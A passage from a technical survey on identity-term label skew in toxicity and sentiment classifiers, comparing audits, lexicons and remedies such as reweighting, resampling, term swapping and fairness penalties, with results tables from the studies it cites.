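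Results from one dataset may not hold for another. The word "black" had almost no skew in the Wikipedia comments, but comments about Black people have the largest skew of any sizeable group in this dataset. People argue about different things on the two sites, and the Wikipedia count also included uses of the word that don't refer to people, such as "black cat" and "black hole".

### Skews and scores in real comments

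The researchers then used the identity labels to test two versions of Perspective. They calculated the three AUC scores discussed earlier with Bikkanur and Zorian's BERT classifiers, plus the average equality gap. For harmless comments, the gap is the chance that a comment about the group scores higher than one that is not about it, minus one half. It can detect a shift in scores that is too small to push harmless comments above toxic ones. The table gives this chance for comments under 100 characters, without subtracting one half, so 50% means no shift.

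| Group | AUC, harmless about the group against toxic about others: version 1 → 6 | Chance that a harmless comment about the group outscores another harmless comment: version 1 → 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | 0.57 → 0.82 | 93% → 80% |
| Black | 0.79 → 0.75 | 85% → 90% |
| Muslim | 0.81 → 0.88 | 84% → 76% |
| Transgender | 0.82 → 0.89 | 84% → 77% |
| White | 0.81 → 0.83 | 83% → 87% |
| Christian | 0.93 → 0.94 | 62% → 59% |

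The counts correlate well with the classifier's behaviour in real comments, but not for the ten Wikipedia terms. Across the 13 groups with more than 100 short comments, the correlation between a group's toxic share and the shift in version 1's scores for harmless comments is 0.79.

That does not prove that skewed counts caused the shift. Civil Comments was the test data, so its skews matter only to the extent that Perspective's training data had similar ones. Borderline comments could also explain the shift. A comment counts as harmless here if fewer than half of its raters called it toxic. Groups that attract a lot of abuse probably attract many borderline comments too, and a good classifier should give those higher scores.

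Template sentences don't have borderline cases, but they make the task look too easy. Version 1 separated toxic from harmless template sentences about gay people with an AUC of 0.98, but its AUC on real short comments about gay or lesbian people was only 0.71.

The results for Black people show what can happen when an audit misses a skew. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, groups whose results did not improve between the two versions, such as Black and Asian people, had received none of the harmless examples that Jigsaw added to balance its training data. This fits the Wikipedia figures, in which "black" would not have stood out.

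### A lexicon of 15,123 terms

Having people label 450,000 comments is expensive, so Klu and Sethi (2023) tried to make automatic matching good enough to use instead. *TIDE* presents a lexicon of 15,123 English identity terms and a tool that finds them in text. Each entry records the group, the part of speech, whether the term can be derogatory and whether it has meanings unrelated to identity. About 91% of the entries are for race and nationality, the rest cover religion or sexuality and gender, and none cover age or disability.

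They tested several matching methods on Civil Comments, treating the crowdworkers' identity labels as correct. The table gives the number of false matches, then the number of missed mentions.

| Method | Race and nationality | Religion | Sexuality and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any matching string of letters | 24,665 / 10 | 424 / 1,572 | 15,657 / 34 |
| Whole words, all listed forms | 4,523 / 27 | 206 / 804 | 2,511 / 125 |
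| Whole words, by dictionary form | 4,079 / 32 | 197 / 1,298 | 2,270 / 103 |
| The same, only if the word describes a person | 2,764 / 586 | 164 / 1,571 | 2,214 / 240 |

Matching only whole words removes 82% of the false matches. The last method also analyses the grammar of the sentence, so that "black" counts in "a black woman" but not in "a black car". Klu and Sethi report that this kind of filtering hurt overall performance because it missed more mentions. Their own counts suggest otherwise, at least for this version, which made 7,539 errors in total, compared with 7,979 without the filter. The best method by their measure was a model they trained to recognise identity terms, but it scored only slightly higher than whole-word matching, at 91.9 against 91.1 out of 100.

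In an audit of label skew, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. False matches dilute a skew, as the texts about bread and buildings did for "old". Missed mentions do little harm if they are random, but the grammar filter's misses may not be random. A filter that looks for people could discard "That film is so gay", which uses the word as an insult for a thing. If such texts are mostly negative, discarding them hides part of the skew that the classifier will learn from.

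The crowdworkers' labels are also an imperfect standard. Klu and Sethi found mistakes in them, and people disagree about what counts as an identity term. When at least five annotators marked the terms in each of 337 comments, their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the tool's suggestions on screen, agreement rose to 0.76 and the typical time per judgement fell from 82.5 seconds to 45.5. Some of that agreement may come from annotators accepting the same suggestions, right or wrong.

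In a separate experiment, annotators judged toxicity while the tool highlighted identity terms and displayed their group and connotation. Agreement rose by 14%, but Klu and Sethi warn that the information could bias the labels. An annotator who has just seen a word flagged as derogatory may well judge the comment more harshly. It is safer to have different people label the sentiment and mark the identities.

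### Newer tools

A longer list of identity terms is more likely to include a group that the auditor would have forgotten, but each added term makes the correction for multiple tests stricter. Meta compiled over 500 terms across about a dozen demographic categories, several times as many categories as TIDE covers. Its researchers started with sample terms, used an algorithm to find similar words and then asked policy experts and others for additions.

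Other tools combine the count with a test of the classifier. TensorFlow's Fairness Indicators calculates a classifier's error rates for each group, with confidence intervals, and comes with software for checking the dataset. *TensorFlow's Fairness Indicators Example Colab* applies it to the identity labels that human annotators assigned in Civil Comments. The tool doesn't identify the groups, so a developer without such labels still has to match terms first. UNMASK doesn't require a list of terms, but its filter could miss a moderate skew.

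A current language model could presumably also replace the crowdworkers and mark which groups each text mentions, including couples like the two mums. Auditors would have to check a sample for each group separately, because a model that missed some groups more often than others would distort the counts. For "bisexual", even perfect identity labels would not have revealed the problem, because the training data had no excess of toxic comments. A substitution test on the trained classifier would have revealed it with a few dozen sentences.

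## Whether correcting the counts removes the association

A developer who finds a skew can change each text's weight in training, repeat or delete texts, add copies with the identity terms swapped, or change the training objective instead of the data. Each remedy suits one cause of the skew and can do harm if the cause is different.

| Remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Weighting | The dataset has too many negative texts about the group, but they are typical ones with correct labels |
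| Resampling | The same, and there are enough texts of the rare kind to repeat |
| Swapping terms | Each text would deserve the same label if it were about another group |
| Penalty on differences between groups | Texts from or about each group should get the same average score |

### Weighting the texts

In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) treat label skew as a sampling problem. Like Gardner and colleagues, they model it as the result of selectively discarding examples, in their case from a fair dataset in which labels don't depend on the identity term. If positive texts about gay people were discarded at the highest rate, each one that remains should count for more.

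In their notation, *Q* is a probability in the fair dataset and *P* one in the real dataset, *y* is the label, *z* is the term, and *S* = 1 means that a text survived. They make four assumptions:

1. The real dataset consists of the surviving texts.
2. In the fair dataset, the label is independent of the term, so *Q*(*y* | *z*) = *Q*(*y*).
3. A text's chance of survival depends only on its label and its term, and is never zero.
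4. The discarding doesn't change how common each term is.

Bayes' rule gives the share of a label among the surviving texts with a term:

P(*y* | *z*) = Q(*S* = 1 | *y*, *z*) × Q(*y* | *z*) / Q(*S* = 1 | *z*)

The second assumption turns Q(*y* | *z*) into Q(*y*), and the fourth turns Q(*S* = 1 | *z*) into Q(*S* = 1). Rearranged, this becomes:

Q(*y*) / P(*y* | *z*) = Q(*S* = 1) / Q(*S* = 1 | *y*, *z*)

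The right-hand side is the average chance of survival divided by the chance for this kind of text, which is exactly the weight needed to undo the discarding. A kind of text that was twice as likely as average to survive should count half. The left-hand side needs only the real data and a value for Q(*y*), for which Zhang and colleagues use the base rate:

weight = P(label) / P(label | term)

The proof is sound, and the fourth assumption hardly matters. Without it, the weights of all texts with a given term are wrong by the same factor, so the balance between their labels does not change.

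For term A in the invented reviews, each negative text gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each positive one 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 80 negative texts then count as 50, and so do the 20 positive ones. In naive Bayes, A's weight falls from 1.35 to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on toxicity, using the same Wikipedia comments, network and template sentences as Dixon and colleagues, and calculated the weights from each comment's identity terms and length.

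| Measure | Original data | Harmless texts added | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 7.41 | 5.29 | 4.80 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 3.67 | 3.07 | 2.49 |

(The first two columns are Dixon and colleagues' results. Their published equality differences are ten times as large, which fits the guess that they added up ten training runs.)

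Weighting reduced the false positive difference by 35% without new data, compared with 29% for adding texts. About two thirds of the measured bias remained.

On Civil Comments, the false positive difference fell from 3.09 to 0.09. But the share of harmless templates that the classifier called toxic also fell, from 3.5% to 0.1%, so there were hardly any false positives left to differ between identity terms. The classifier also missed slightly fewer toxic templates, so it had not simply become more lenient. The false negative difference fell only from 3.32 to 2.54, and this drop was not statistically significant.

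### When weighting goes wrong

Weighting changes how much a label counts, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of the 100 texts with term A are really positive and that prejudiced raters marked 30 of those as negative. The counts are again 80 and 20, so the weights are the same. The 30 mislabelled texts still make up three eighths of the negative total. The 20 positive texts that the raters got right, presumably the most enthusiastic ones, now count as 50. A classifier could learn that enthusiastic texts about the group are positive and mildly favourable ones are negative. The problem would also be harder to find than before weighting, because the weighted counts would show no skew.

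Weighting can also create an association. In one set of the invented reviews, the word "awful" explained all of A's skew, and logistic regression gave A a coefficient of zero. Weighting the reviews by 0.625 and 2.5 divides the odds of "negative" by four for every review that mentions A, regardless of its other words. Logistic regression has to give A a coefficient of −ln 4 = −1.39 to fit this. The predicted probability that a neutral sentence with A is negative then drops from 40% to 14%. The second assumption doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the labels independent of the term overall. A classifier ignores the term only if the labels are also independent of it given the other words.

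Collecting texts by searching for insults violates the third assumption, because the search selects texts by words other than the identity term. Weights can still correct the totals, but the negative texts about the group will still be mostly insults.

When a term is rare, its weights depend on very few texts. Only one of the about 38 Wikipedia comments containing "bisexual" is toxic. Weights computed directly from the counts would make that comment count as 3.6 comments and slightly reduce the weight of the harmless ones. But the classifier already called too many harmless sentences about bisexual people toxic, so this correction would push it toward more of the same errors.

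### Repeating and deleting texts

Resampling changes the totals by repeating the rarer kind of text (over-sampling) or deleting some of the more common kind (under-sampling). For term A, a developer could use each positive text four times or delete 60 negative ones.

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, sorted the Civil Comments dataset into four categories by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity group. They then repeated or deleted comments, and added some machine-generated paraphrases of template sentences, until each category had 50,000 comments.

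After resampling, the AUC of Reichert and colleagues' best network rose from 0.76 to 0.82, but its false positive rate also rose, from 3% to 11% among comments that mention a group and from 1% to 6% among the rest. They count this as less bias because the first rate is now about twice the second, down from three times, although the difference between the two rates grew from 2 points to 5. The false positives rose because half of the resampled comments were toxic, compared with 8% of the original ones.

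Reichert and colleagues also compared the resampled network with Perspective on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention an identity group, assuming that none of the tweets was toxic. The network flagged 6.9% and Perspective 10.3%. This doesn't show that resampling helped, because the comparison leaves out the network's earlier version, which produced far fewer false positives in the main test and would probably have flagged fewer tweets too. The tweets that only the resampled network got wrong included a greeting for Ramadan and one for Transgender Day of Visibility. Reichert and colleagues attribute these errors to the small number of training comments about religion and sexuality.

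Another weakness is that their categories combine all identity groups. In the audit of Civil Comments, 28% of comments about gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 9% of comments about Christians. Making half of all identity comments toxic multiplies the odds of a toxic label by about 5.7 for every group. This raises the two shares to roughly 69% and 36%, and widens the gap between them from 19 to 33 percentage points.

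### Rare texts and large models

A pretrained model can memorise texts that are repeated too often in training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments, which has about eight harmless comments for each toxic one. The study balanced only the two labels, either by showing the toxic comments more often or by giving them larger weights. It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and group the model handles worst. Over a long training run, both methods made this accuracy collapse to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfitted to the rarest comments. Stopping the training early seems to prevent the collapse.

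Deleting harmless comments also avoided it, but deletion leaves few harmless comments that contain rare terms. Cutting the harmless comments to an eighth would leave about five of the 37 that contain "bisexual". Combining some deletion with some repetition worked best on Civil Comments.

A method that takes less computation avoids most of this trouble. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set of texts with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for toxicity, using the patterns that UNMASK had found in place of human group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59% to 72% for BERT and from 56% to 72% for RoBERTa, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Average accuracy can fall further. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports a similar worst-group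 gain from human group labels, from 57% to 70%, but average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both the original training data and the new texts used to retrain the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the new texts were better balanced than the original data, although earlier work had suggested that it helps even when they are just as skewed. On Civil Comments, retraining the last layer at a given balance worked about as well as training the whole model at that balance.

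These results are more encouraging than Steed and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa kept its pattern of bias after they trimmed the toxic mentions, but the two studies measure different things. Worst-group accuracy also falls when a model misses abuse, and a model trained on mostly harmless comments misses a lot of abuse, whoever it is about. Part of the gain may therefore come from balancing the labels, with no change in how the model treats identity terms. And 72% is still 19 points below BERT's average accuracy.

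Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's correction methods trains a simple model on the shortcuts alone, so that the main model focuses on what the simple one can't explain. When the shortcuts included identity terms as well as insults, the classifier did better on harmless comments about each of the eight groups but worse on toxic ones.

### Swapping the terms

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each text with the identity term swapped and the label unchanged, as in Jentzsch and Turan's balanced film reviews. This gives the groups the same share of negative labels but doesn't bring that share to the base rate. If 80 of 100 texts with term A and 50 of 100 texts with term B are negative, swapping every text gives each term 130 negative texts and 70 positive ones, or 65% negative. The classifier would pass a substitution test between A and B while rating both groups too negatively, and B's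 negative share would have risen from 50%.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared augmentation with two alternatives on a toxicity classifier. One replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The other keeps the terms and adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × average |score of a text − score of its swapped copy|

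A larger λ forces the two scores closer together. The table shows how much swapping the term changed the toxicity probability, on average. The researchers used 35 terms in training and held others back.

| Method | Real harmless comments | Harmless templates | Toxic templates | Real harmless comments, held-back terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
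| Placeholder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Augmentation barely helped on real comments and worsened results on the harmless templates. A few random swaps among so many terms may leave a word like "gay" mostly in its original, skewed comments. The penalty nearly closed the gap for the terms used in training, but no method reduced it much for other terms. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 throughout.

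The placeholder equalized the scores perfectly, but equal scores can still be too high. "Some people are gay" originally had a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" had 0.02. Both scored 0.61 with the placeholder and 0.14 with the penalty. The score of 0.14 is much closer to what a harmless sentence should get.

All three methods fail if swapping the identity term changes the correct label. "That's so gay" is insulting and negative, but "That's so straight" is usually neither. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original classifier caught but the penalised one missed. One of the researchers judged that swapping the term could change the correct label for 27 of them. Some swaps also produce nonsense, such as "He gives birth", which Zhang and colleagues cite. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) tries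 to avoid both problems by keeping only copies that are close in meaning to the original.

Zhang and colleagues compared swapping with weighting on about 12,000 tweets labelled as sexist or normal, using a network built on GloVe vectors. They also tried vectors from which other researchers had removed gender associations.

| Method | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on templates | AUC on ordinary tweets |
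|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.673 | 0.920 |
| Swapping | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.651 | 0.911 |
| Weighting | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.686 | 0.897 |
| Adjusted vectors only | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.624 | 0.900 |
| Weighting and adjusted vectors | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.647 | 0.881 |

Swapping made the error rates more equal than weighting did, but the classifier got no better at recognising sexist templates. Correcting either the task data or the pretrained vectors removed over half of each difference, and correcting both removed most of what was left. This suggests the bias came from both the data and the vectors. Steed and colleagues concluded the same for RoBERTa, but here each correction was also worth making alone. Every correction reduced accuracy on ordinary tweets.

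*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) uses "counterfactually augmented data" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean texts that people have edited as little as possible to reverse the label, for instance from a positive tweet to a negative one. If the editors leave the identity term alone, every text containing it is paired with one that has the opposite label, so exactly half of the texts with the term are negative. This takes far more work than swapping words, but each new text's label is correct by design.

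### Margins and penalties by group

Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021) changed only the training objective in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*. Their experiment is one of the few here on sentiment, and uses tweets labelled happy or sad according to their emoji. However, the groups are Black and white tweet authors, not people mentioned in the tweets.

They started from an existing method that requires the score of the right label to beat the other by a margin. The margin is larger for rarer labels:

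margin = *C* / *n*^(1/4)

Here *n* is the number of training texts with the label, and the developer chooses *C*. A label with 625 texts gets twice the margin of one with 10,000, because the fourth roots are 5 and 10. Subramanian and colleagues describe their versions as making the margin depend on the group too, but in their formulas it depends only on the label. One version accounts for the group separately, by giving each combination of label and group its own weight. The most successful version adds a penalty for any distance between a group's average output and the overall average.

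The experiment varied the skew by changing who wrote the tweets, while keeping equal numbers of happy and sad ones. At a skew of 80%, Black authors wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. Fairness is 1 minus the average of two gaps between the groups: the gap in the share of happy tweets that the classifier labels correctly, and the same gap for sad tweets.

| Skew | Fairness, ordinary training | Fairness, margin and weights | Fairness, margin and penalty |
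|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (none) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The score's steady fall under ordinary training is good evidence that skewed labels cause unequal treatment in a sentiment task. Even without skew, the score was only 0.87, so some of the gap has another source. The penalty removed nearly all the effect of the skew, and at 80% it barely changed the F-score, a measure of accuracy (0.73, compared with 0.72).

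The test tweets in this experiment were evenly split, which favors a penalty that pulls the groups' average scores together. In a second experiment, the test tweets had the same 80% skew as the training tweets, and 70% to 90% of the tweets were happy. There the penalty raised fairness to about 0.85, from a range of 0.62 to 0.70, but lowered the F-score by 2 to 3 points. If one group's texts really are sadder, as in the usage explanation of label skew, a classifier must make some errors to give the groups equal average scores.

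### Using a corrected model on new data

Correcting every dataset is laborious, so it would be convenient to correct a model once and share it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this works with RoBERTa. To correct the model, they fine-tuned it on one dataset with a penalty whenever deleting an identity term changed its output. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without the penalty.

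The table shows how unevenly hate speech classifiers' false positives are spread across identity terms, measured on template sentences. The posts came from the social network Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Training | Half of Gab, then the other half | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only, no correction | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both, no correction | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
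| Both, correction on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with correction | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both sets of posts came from the same source, much of the correction remained. For a new source, comparing with the first row overstates the correction's effect, because most of the improvement came from the additional training data. For Gab, the unevenness fell by 7.8 with the corrected model and by 6.0 with an uncorrected one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Correcting the model directly on the final dataset worked much better.

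Correcting two biases at once was less reliable. One model corrected for both identity terms and African American dialect scored 21.3 on Gab, slightly worse than with no earlier training. Jin and colleagues accept that developers may still need to test for bias after the final fine-tuning.

Corrections to the counts themselves were not tested. A correction confined to the last layer would be lost when the next developer replaces that layer.

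### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing words across labels cannot eliminate spurious associations. In their four-text training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But each pair of words does, and a model that memorises the pairs will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

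Balancing the pairs as well would leave combinations of three words unbalanced, and so on. If a developer balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each whole text would be equally likely to have either label, and a model would have nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any point in between is a useful place to stop. They also think many of these correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation can reasonably assume so.

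Balancing a short list of identity terms is a much smaller aim. A sentiment classifier needs to associate "gift" with positive sentiment, but it can work without associating "Muslim" with positive or negative sentiment. Schwartz and Stanovsky also make an exception for social biases, where they consider balancing limited but not undesirable.

Weighting about 50 identity terms lowered the AUC on ordinary comments by at most 0.006, although the loss on the sexist tweets was larger. Balancing can have little effect on accuracy even for words that do express sentiment. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on film reviews balanced for words such as "stupid" and "superb", accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.9%.

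Balancing the labels for each identity term can still leave its combinations with other words unbalanced. If "Muslim" appears in 50 positive texts about weddings and 50 negative ones about a neighbourhood, its labels are balanced, but a classifier can still learn that "Muslim neighbourhood" is negative. Fifty identity terms and a vocabulary of 28,000 words make 1.4 million pairs, most of which will never occur in the data. A developer who has balanced the terms therefore still needs a substitution test, with more varied sentences than "I am gay".

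Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let a model decline to answer. They gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised that a film turned out differently than expected. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, yet the model rated it positive with 99.99% confidence. A classifier that must choose between two labels has to rely on weak clues in such cases, and these can include identity terms. Adding a "neutral" or "unclear" label reduces the need to rely on them.

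They also suggested replacing large training sets with a few examples in a prompt. That leaves few counts to correct but does not address associations learned in pretraining. Recent work on balancing mostly concerns smaller models. Hill and colleagues used BERT-sized models for text, as did Ravuru and Srivastava, and *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) includes reweighting in its tests of fine-tuned models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. These studies confirm that balance matters for fine-tuned classifiers but only partly solves the problem. Neither finding has been properly tested on the largest current models or on identity terms in sentiment data.
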